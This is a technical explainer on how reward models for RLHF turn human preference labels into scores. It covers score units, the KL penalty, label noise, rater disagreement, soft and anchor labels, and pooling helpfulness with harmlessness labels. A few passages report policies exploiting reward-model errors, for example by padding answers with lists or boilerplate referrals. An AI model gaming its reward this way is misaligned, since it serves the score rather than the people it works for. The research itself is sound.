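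The rescaling was essential. WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4, and a gap of 0.2 would mean a 55% preference if it were read as log-odds. But on the half of the pairs with gaps above 0.2, the model picked the right response 87% of the time, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The low calibration error therefore shows that WildReward's gaps are a good guide to confidence once rescaled, but it doesn't show that the raw gaps were log-odds. The benchmark also marks only one response in each pair as correct, so the result measures how often the model is right, not what share of people agree with it.

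Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, came closer to measuring shares of opinion. They studied language models acting as judges, which aren't Bradley–Terry reward models but also have to turn an internal preference into a probability. For each of 1,000 test prompts, they collected ten votes from a stronger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with varied personas. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083 for the judge Gemma-2-9B and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma's agreement with the majority vote stayed at 80.7%, as expected, because temperature scaling changes only the unit of score.

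Li and colleagues also retrained the judges to predict the vote shares directly. For Gemma, their best method had a calibration error of 0.088, no better than temperature scaling, but it agreed with the majority more often, at 87.1%. For Qwen, it beat temperature scaling on both measures. A wrong unit seems to explain some but not all of these judges' error. The votes came from a language model playing roles, so results with human voters might differ.

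A more flexible alternative is isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function from scores to observed win rates. But as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, a mapping fitted before reinforcement learning becomes outdated during training, because the policy improves and its scores move into a new range. Anthropic had the same problem in 2022 and responded by collecting new comparisons from the latest policies about once a week and retraining the reward models on them.

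### The unit in policy training

During reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the unit of score determines how far the policy moves. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, a score gap of d between two responses multiplies the ratio of the higher-scored response's probability to the other's by e^(d/β). With a gap of 1.10 and β = 1, this factor is about 3. With β = 0.1, it is about 3^10, or 59,049.

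In the earlier example, the starting model writes response A 20% of the time and raters prefer it at odds of 3 to 1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises A's share under the best policy from 43% to 99.99%. When β is 0.1, even a 60% preference between two responses that start out equally likely gives the favourite a 98% share. The size of the penalty determines whether the policy reproduces the raters' division of opinion or almost always writes what most of them prefer.

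The raters' sensitivity affects the outcome as much as β does. If raters are half as sensitive, the factor at β = 0.1 drops from 59,049 to 243, even though the responses are the same. Halving β then restores the original policy. So a value of β that works well with one reward model is little help in choosing the value for another, unless both models' scores are on the same scale.

Bai and colleagues chose β = 0.001. With this value, fully optimizing the penalized reward would multiply the relative probability of a response preferred 3 to 1 by 3 to the thousandth power, a number with 478 digits. Training ends long before the policy gets that far. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and the researchers suspected that it was unnecessary. In such a run, the unit of score matters mainly because it affects the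 size of the training steps. Some algorithms remove even this effect. GRPO, a common one, divides the scores of the responses sampled for each prompt by their standard deviation, so doubling every score has no effect.

In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so the order of the scores matters but the size of one unit does not.

Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, though they write that there is "no good reason" for this beyond simplicity and precedent. They suspected that penalising bad replies more heavily might be better.

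### Whether order is enough

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of the paper discussed in the first section, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) require only that a reward model rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Bradley–Terry scores have this property, but so does any increasing function of them, so in their view the gap between two scores doesn't need to be any particular size.

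Their alternative is an ordinary binary classifier. Each response is a separate example, labelled 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, and the classifier's output serves as the score. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it also scores the winner higher, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. Developers can therefore limit ranking errors by training the classifier well, using any standard classification method.

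To compare the approaches, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments, combining six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of labelled data and five random seeds. They conclude that classifiers are an effective alternative to Bradley–Terry models. This argument is sound for best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen.

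Two reward models that rank every response identically can still train different policies under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Consider three responses that the starting model is equally likely to write, with scores of 2.20, 1.10 and 0. With a penalty weight β of 1, the best policy writes them 69%, 23% and 8% of the time. Lowering the top score to 1.20 keeps the order but changes these shares to 45%, 41% and 14%. Changing β cannot restore the original shares, because it scales every gap between scores by the same factor.

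In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that log-odds are a poor choice of reward because they keep rising as the preference rate approaches 100%. Suppose raters prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and a second response 99.9% of the time. The second scores 2.31 higher, so with β = 1 the policy multiplies its probability relative to the first by about 10. A person would probably see little difference between the two responses, and the reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably.

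They propose to start from what the policy should do. Call a response good if raters would prefer it to the reference, and ask for a policy that favours responses in proportion to their probability of being good. Because the best policy under the KL penalty weights each response by e^(reward/β), the reward that achieves this at β = 1 is the logarithm of that probability,

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference's score. Well below the reference, u rises almost point for point with r, and well above it u is nearly flat. In the example the factor of 10 shrinks to 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Most of the incentive now lies in repairing bad responses, as Bai and colleagues had suggested. Subtracting r_ref also removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, without which the curve would bend at a different level of quality for every prompt.

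Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than policies trained on raw scores. They also used fewer tricks that the reward models scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as the policy formula predicts, and applying the curve without the reference made results worse.

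Two automatic judges supplied these win rates. One was a larger reward model trained on the same data. It counted a helpful response as a win if the response beat the 85th percentile, which gave the transformation an advantage because it rewards policies for passing that same threshold. The other judge, a language model asked which response was better, did not give it this advantage, and its results also favoured the transformation. The case for levelling off is therefore reasonable, but it has not been tested with people.

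The size of score gaps matters most when developers add the scores of several reward models. Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and prefer another response 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. The raw gaps sum to 4.39 in both cases, so the second response's high harmlessness fully offsets its low helpfulness. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 against 0.45 and favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This treats the two judgments as independent for any given response. In the experiments, the transformed sum produced more balanced responses and more that beat the starting model's median on both qualities, even with best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection doesn't depend on the unit of a single reward model, but it does depend on the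 relative units of two models whose scores are added. If the helpfulness raters were twice as consistent as the harmlessness raters, helpfulness would count double in a raw sum.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that correct order is not enough for fast learning either. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses. When it is low, the likely responses earn nearly the same reward, so the training signal is weak. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore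 still make training arbitrarily slow if its scores for the likely responses differ by tiny amounts.

They demonstrated this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgments and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The other five had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed model, and six reward models is a small sample.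 Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall when the reward model was imperfect.

Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their result concerns how far a model separates likely responses relative to its overall range, not how large its scores are. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so raters half as sensitive would leave a quarter of the variance. A developer can undo this uniform loss of sensitivity by doubling the scores. But doubling preserves the proportions between gaps, so it cannot correct a model that has squeezed the likely responses together and kept the unlikely ones far apart.

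## Flipped labels, split raters and pairs labelled once

When raters become less sensitive to quality, every score gap shrinks by the same factor. Mistaken labels also shrink gaps, but unevenly, and some kinds of mistake reverse them. To study mistaken labels, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly selected share of the records (the flip rate) and trained reward models on the altered data.

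They used four public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF), the machine-labelled UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and safety comparisons from SafeRLHF. The table shows what share of its peak accuracy each reward model kept at a 30% flip rate.

| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
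| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls little until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak makes the loss look a little smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that peaks at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of that peak by guessing, so the 78.9% in the table may represent a serious loss.

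The models' confidence changed much more, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as the flip rate rose. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. This was apparently because the original model was overconfident on this benchmark and the flips narrowed the gaps between scores. The model trained on flipped labels had not learned anything new about the responses. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can reach a calibration error of zero by giving every pair a probability of 50%.

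### What flips do to a gap

Suppose a rater from the pool prefers A with probability p, and a share e of all labels, chosen at random, comes out the wrong way round. A label for A is then either a correct record of a preference for A or a wrong record of a preference for B, so its probability is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With unlimited data, the reward model fits the log-odds of p′ instead of p. At a flip rate of 10%, a preference of 90% becomes 82%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

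| Preference probability | Gap without flips | Gap with 10% flips | Gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The last row gives the maximum gap, 2.20, because with 10% of labels flipped, even a response that every rater prefers wins only 90% of its comparisons. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth and large ones by more than half, so temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same number, cannot fully correct the shrinkage.

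The direction of each preference survives. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½),

so p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p for any flip rate below one half. Accuracy depends only on this direction, which is why the models of Shen and colleagues kept most of theirs. With unlimited data they would have lost none. But the number of labels needed to tell which response is ahead grows roughly as one over the square of the distance from 50%. At a flip rate of 30% that distance shrinks to 40% of its original size, so the same certainty takes about six times as many labels.

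Random flips also break the additivity of log-odds, so a dataset can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if the raters' actual preferences fit it. In the running example, raters prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time, which fits the model exactly. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, these rates become 70%, 70% and 82%. Under the model, the first two rates imply 84% for A over C, so no set of scores reproduces all three.

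Raters probably mislabel close pairs more often than clear ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this kind of noise in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. In one version of the data, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew each label at random using the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the model's scores, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the first version. Under this formula, a label contradicts the scores 45% of the time when the two scores differ by 0.2, and 10% of the time when they differ by 2.20.

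They then trained small reward models on growing amounts of data and used each one for best-of-n selection. In both versions, the best result, as scored by the large model, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how well the curve fits the results, so they can't be used to work out how much the noise reduced the reward.

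A third of the labels contradicted the large model's ranking, but with unlimited data they would not have distorted the score gaps, because a model fitted to labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the gaps that produced them. The size of a gap is estimated from how often the lower-scored response wins. If the higher-scored response always wins, the labels give only the order, and no finite gap fits them. A uniform flip rate of 33.6%, by contrast, would have capped every gap at 0.68. We can therefore infer little about the scores from the share of "wrong" labels unless we also know which pairs they fall on.

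Mistakes that favour one kind of response can do worse than shrink a gap. Let A be a short, correct answer and B a long answer with an error in it. Raters who read carefully would prefer A 60% of the time. But suppose hurried raters miss the error, so that 30% of the preferences for A turn into labels for B, while only 5% of those for B turn into labels for A. The share of labels for A is then

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 44%,

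and the gap changes from 0.41 to −0.24. In total, 20% of the labels are wrong. If the same 20% had fallen at random, A would still have won 56% of them. With these two error rates, B comes out ahead on every pair where careful raters would prefer A less than 69% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same hurried raters only makes the model more certain of the wrong answer, and a network trained on many such pairs will learn to score length itself.

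### Assuming that raters sometimes guess

If developers know how often raters make mistakes, they can build that rate into the model's prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. The researchers assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors however obvious the choice, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model the chance of an error falls to zero as the gap in reward between the clips grows.

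Half of all random answers are right by luck, so guessing 10% of the time corresponds to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability becomes

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.90 σ(d),

which always lies between 5% and 95%. If q is the share of labels for A, the fitted gap is

d = log((q − 0.05) / (0.95 − q)).

When 75% of the labels favour A, the gap is 1.25 instead of 1.10. At 90% it is 2.83 instead of 2.20, and at 95% it grows without limit. The gap now estimates the log-odds for a hypothetical rater who never guesses. The correction stretches large gaps more than small ones, so it changes their proportions as well as their size. Christiano and colleagues afterwards rescaled all rewards to a fixed spread, which removes the change in overall size but not the change in proportions.

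The correction also limits the influence of a surprising label. Suppose the model gives A a 1% chance before any allowance for guessing, and the label favors A. In the plain model, this label pushes the gap with a weight of 0.99, almost the maximum. With the correction, the weight is 0.15, because under the corrected model the label is probably a guess.

This helps only if the assumed rate is about right. If raters never guess and 94% of them prefer A, the true gap is 2.75, but the corrected model estimates 4.49 because it treats nearly all of the dissenting 6% as mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the rate from the data instead. Christiano and colleagues also did not test the correction when they removed parts of their method one at a time, so it is hard to say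 how much it contributed.

### Raters who really disagree

Raters who dissent may have good reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several raters per pair. They found that raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, counting a disagreement only when at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

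They sorted examples by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. Errors in the responses, which raters might miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, so these figures are rough, but they still make it hard to attribute most disagreement to carelessness, since a rater who chooses a short answer because they prefer it has not mislabelled the pair.

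For a single pair, the loss treats a split caused by taste the same as one caused by mistakes. An even split should bring the reward gap between the two responses to zero, but a trained network may not get there. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, once with a single majority label per pair and once with every rater's label as a separate record. On test pairs where no rater opposed the majority, the majority-trained model gave its favoured response a 79% chance on average, and the model trained on every label gave it 67%. Including the dissenting labels therefore narrowed the gaps, but each model still predicted similar gaps for pairs that divided the raters and pairs on which they agreed.

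A likely explanation is that a network can give a contested pair a small gap only if it can detect from the text that people will disagree. Otherwise, it minimizes its loss by predicting somewhat smaller gaps for all pairs. The rule that disagreement shrinks the gap therefore holds for groups of pairs that the network cannot distinguish, and a small gap on one pair is weak evidence that its raters disagreed.

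*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft labels more widely. A hard label records only the majority's choice, while a soft label records the share of raters who made it. If three raters in four prefer A, the loss on the soft label is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10. The hard label is the same as it would be for a unanimous vote, so its loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. The loss on the soft label equals the average loss on the four separate votes, so combining the votes into a soft label discards no information that the reward model could have used.

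As expected, soft labels produced smaller gaps overall. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because Fang and colleagues compared the overall gaps of two models, not one model's gaps on contested and uncontested pairs. The table shows how well Fang and colleagues' smallest reward models, with one billion parameters, predicted the correct response on RewardBench. The loss is the pairwise logistic loss, and a model that always assigns each response a 50% chance of being correct has a loss of 0.69.

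| Training data | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Loss, soft labels | Loss, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.72 | 1.28 |

On MultiPref, hard labels gave the more accurate model, but its loss was far worse than predicting 50% for every pair would give, because it was very confident when it was wrong. Neither model performed well, and the soft-label one did worse than guessing. With an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, soft labels gave higher accuracy (72.6% against 69.0%) and lower loss (0.58 against 0.90). On HelpSteer2, soft and hard labels gave nearly the same results. Soft labels usually give better probabilities, but their effect on accuracy varies.

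Two features of these data limit the comparison. The voters in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, not people, and Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with an evenly split vote. Those pairs would most directly train a model to predict a gap of zero.

The reward models were also used for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, with UltraRM-13b, another reward model, as the judge. In best-of-n selection, soft and hard labels gave similar results. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the hard-label model soon deteriorated as it exploited the model's errors, while the policy trained with the soft-label model held up better. Exaggerated reward gaps should cause this difference, since their size affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-n selection. However, this is a single experiment with a small policy and an automatic judge.

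### A separate output for disagreement

Soft labels leave one number to do two jobs. A gap near zero may mean that everyone finds the responses about equally good, or that half the raters love A and the other half love B. Several researchers have therefore given the reward model a second output, for how widely opinions of a response vary. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, a rater's opinion of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r, which serves as the score, and standard deviation s, the spread. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

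P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Thurstone's counterpart to the logistic function.

Comparisons alone cannot separate the two outputs, because doubling every score r and every spread s leaves each predicted probability unchanged. For the same reason, they cannot separate quality from the noise in raters' judgments. The plain Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem only by fixing the spread in advance. When Fang and colleagues trained the two-output model on HelpSteer2 comparisons, its scores and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread could not serve as a separate measure of disagreement.

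Their remedy is to add labels for individual responses. Each response in an extra dataset gets two yes-or-no anchor labels, which record whether it reaches a low standard τ₁ and a high standard τ₂. The model predicts that it reaches standard τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities, then r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

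s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

If the standards are at −1 and 1, two responses that each reach the high standard half the time both have a score of 1. If one reaches the low standard 98% of the time and the other only 84% of the time, their spreads are 1 and 2. Unlike comparisons, the standards also provide a zero point and a unit that stay the same across prompts.

In simulations where the true scores and spreads were known, the anchors allowed the model to recover both. On real data, they weakened the correlation between the two outputs. They also raised the RewardBench accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% with the spread alone to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored versions scored between 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% scored by the plain Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels.

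It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from separating quality from disagreement. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork, and two language-model judges. Skywork alone reaches 93.1% on RewardBench, so a model trained on its labels should improve even if the spread output were useless. And since each judge gives a response only one label, the estimated spread may partly measure how hard that label is to predict rather than how much people's opinions differ. Anchor labels from many human raters would allow a better test, but would cost more.

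The spread can still be useful. When Fang and colleagues selected responses by a low quantile of the estimated distribution, which penalises a wide spread, the judge gave the selected responses higher scores. But a developer who does this is deciding, without evidence from the comparisons either way, that a response most people find decent is better than one that some people love and others dislike.

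### One label per pair

Most preference data contain neither shares of raters nor anchors, because only one rater has seen each pair. The observed preference frequency is then 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. If the true preference probability is 80%, the right gap is 1.39, but a single label can't show that. Adding a few more labels doesn't reliably fix this, because four raters who choose by tossing coins will still all agree one time in eight.

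In practice the gaps stay finite, partly because the loss loses its force. The push from each label is 1 − σ(d). If a gap starts at zero and widens at this rate, then after a time t it satisfies

d + e^d = t + 1.

The gap reaches 2.20 at about t = 10 and 4.60 at about t = 103. Each further unit takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before, so a developer who makes one pass over the data stops long before the gap becomes extreme.

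Regularisation, which penalises large scores or large weights in the network, stops the growth. With a penalty of (λ/2)d² on a single pair, the gap d settles where 1 − σ(d) = λd. The gap is 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. The rater's label therefore determines only the sign of the gap, because its size depends on the developer's choice of λ. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which at least ties the penalty's strength to how well the model predicts new choices.

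When each pair is labelled once, the gap between two scores gets its meaning mainly from the network treating similar pairs alike. Suppose a network can't distinguish ten pairs in any relevant way, and eight of their ten labels favour the more concise response. It must give all ten pairs the same gap, and the gap that minimises the loss is log(8/2), or 1.39. This corresponds to a probability of 80%, which is a frequency across pairs, not across raters of one pair. The same labels, and so the same gap, could come from raters who split 80 to 20 on every pair, or from raters who unanimously preferred the concise response in eight pairs and the other response in two, for reasons the network doesn't capture.

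Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of sharing can work if the true reward is a smooth function of a numerical representation of the text. A suitable network's predicted probabilities then approach the true ones as the data grow, even when each response appears in only one comparison. The reward gaps computed from those probabilities are less reliable, because an error in a probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the gap. This factor is 4 at p = 50% and 101 at p = 99%, so they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

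The experiment by Aouad and colleagues supports this for ranking. Each response appeared in exactly one pair, and in the noiseless version a deterministic rule produced every label, so even the true log-odds were infinite. After one pass over the data, the small reward models still selected better responses as the number of comparisons grew.

Direct preference optimization is more exposed to this problem because it applies the loss to the policy itself. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar and colleagues objected in 2023 that it can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic. Its implicit score gap is β times the change in the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so a gap that grows without limit drives the rejected response's relative probability to zero, however large β is. The KL penalty was supposed to prevent the policy from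 moving so far. With a true preference of 80% for the chosen response and β = 1, the policy should multiply the ratio by 4. But if the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so no finite ratio minimizes it.

Label smoothing keeps the reward gap finite by setting the target probability that the chosen response is preferred to 1 − ε instead of 1. For a pair with one label, the loss is then lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 2.94 for ε = 0.05. For a pair with many labels, the target becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p, the same formula as for random flips. Swapping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback was therefore equivalent, on average, to heavy label smoothing (ε = 0.3), which helps to explain why the calibration error fell.

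Smoothing and the allowance for guessing in Christiano and colleagues' work both avoid treating a label as certain, but they move the scores in opposite directions. Smoothing narrows the gaps by changing the target, while the allowance for guessing changes the prediction, so a wider gap is needed to match the same labels. A developer who believes the raters made mistakes and wants to know what they would have preferred without them should allow for guessing. Smoothing suits a developer who thinks there are too few labels to justify large gaps. It limits the gap to 2.20 whether raters would split 55 to 45 on a pair or all agree, and only more labels, on those pairs or similar ones, can distinguish the two cases.

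## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one reward model

Raters sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data mix helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a reward model trained on both receives the prompt and the responses but not which question the rater was answering. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden context too, and so is whatever makes one person choose differently on different days.

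To see what hidden context does, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B into three reward models: one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. In the original data, the two kinds of label came with such different prompts that the prompt usually revealed which question the crowdworkers had answered, and the pooled model learned to score by the matching criterion. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the crowdworkers, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had.

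The test used 187 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The researchers counted how often each model scored the unsafe response higher, and also measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

| Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

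The harmlessness model nearly always scored the safe response higher, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy, but it scored the unsafe response higher on 47 prompts (25.1%), compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. Sampling error on the pooled figure is about three percentage points, too small to explain the difference. However, the researchers relabelled the data specifically to hide which criterion was used, so the 25.1% doesn't estimate how often a model trained on Anthropic's original mixture would score the unsafe response higher.

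### How pooling weighs the two criteria

For a single pair of responses, pooling averages the preference probabilities. Suppose a share h of helpfulness raters and a share k of harmlessness raters prefer the unsafe response, and a share w of the labels concerns harmlessness. The probability that a label favours the unsafe response is then

p = (1 − w)h + wk,

and the fitted score gap is the log-odds of p. With h = 80%, k = 5% and equal numbers of labels, p is 42.5%, and the safe response scores 0.30 higher. If only 30% of the labels concern harmlessness, p rises to 57.5%, and the unsafe response scores 0.30 higher. The order changes where w is 40%. The number of labels of each kind therefore sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, even if the developers chose those numbers for reasons of cost.

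When there are equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the response preferred by the larger majority scores higher. If 97% of helpfulness raters prefer the unsafe response and 95% of harmlessness raters prefer the safe one, the unsafe response scores slightly higher. The amount of harm it could do affects its score only by making more raters reject it.

### Why scores rank responses by Borda score

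With more than two responses to a prompt, the pooled fit follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 80% of the time, A's Borda score is 70%.

Suppose a prompt has n responses, raters compare every pair equally often, and each response can take any score. Let p_ij be the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

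L = −Σ [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − p_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. As in the case of two responses, each pair containing i contributes σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij to the derivative with respect to r_i. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero, so

Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} p_ij.

Dividing both sides by n − 1 gives response i's predicted average win rate on the left and its observed average win rate, the Borda score B_i, on the right. As it did for the two camps with opposite rankings, the fit matches every response's average win rate, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong.

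The ranking follows in one more step. Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if each response also met itself and tied, and define f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j), with the sum now over all n responses. The condition becomes

f(r_i) = ½ + (n − 1)B_i.

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. One response therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

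Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result with a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a finite minimum exists. The penalty adds a term λr_i to the left side of the condition for each response. This term also increases with the score, so the ranking stays the same, but the predicted averages no longer exactly match the observed ones.

Mathematicians have found this identity several times. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo, then to Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech, all of whom assumed that the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption. The paper credits Anderson and colleagues with the form closest to its own, and Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF.

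Their survey also lists the conditions for this result. Both responses in a comparison must come from the same distribution, so that every response is compared with the same mix of responses. The result can fail if some pairs are compared more often than others, as is normal on Chatbot Arena. The preference probabilities must also be known exactly, each response must have a score that can be set independently of the others, and the loss must have a finite minimum.

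Reward models rarely meet these conditions, since most prompts have only one labelled pair and a single network computes all the scores. The theorem therefore can't predict the 25.1% in the experiment, which depends on how the network generalised from one prompt to another. Sharing a network can also break a guarantee that Borda scores provide. If every rater prefers A to B, A has the higher Borda score, because anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it. But Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A. Such a model uses the same weights for all comparisons, and the weights that fit them best overall may rank the unanimous pair incorrectly.

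If random mistakes flip labels at rate e, each preference probability p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. A Borda score B is an average of such probabilities, so it becomes e + (1 − 2e)B. The Borda scores therefore keep their order when e is below one half. By the theorem, the fitted scores also keep their order, given unlimited data, even where the flips break the additivity of log-odds.

### Why strength of preference has no effect

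A rater supplies one label whether they slightly prefer a response or badly need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Some responses mention a government grant for low-income students, but most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by

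0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

The response that omits the grant scores 1.39 higher because 80% of the labels favour it. After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1, the assistant's odds of omitting the grant are four times what they were. The gap would be 1.39 whether low-income students gained 2 units or 2,000, although mentioning the grant gives higher average utility whenever they gain more than 4.

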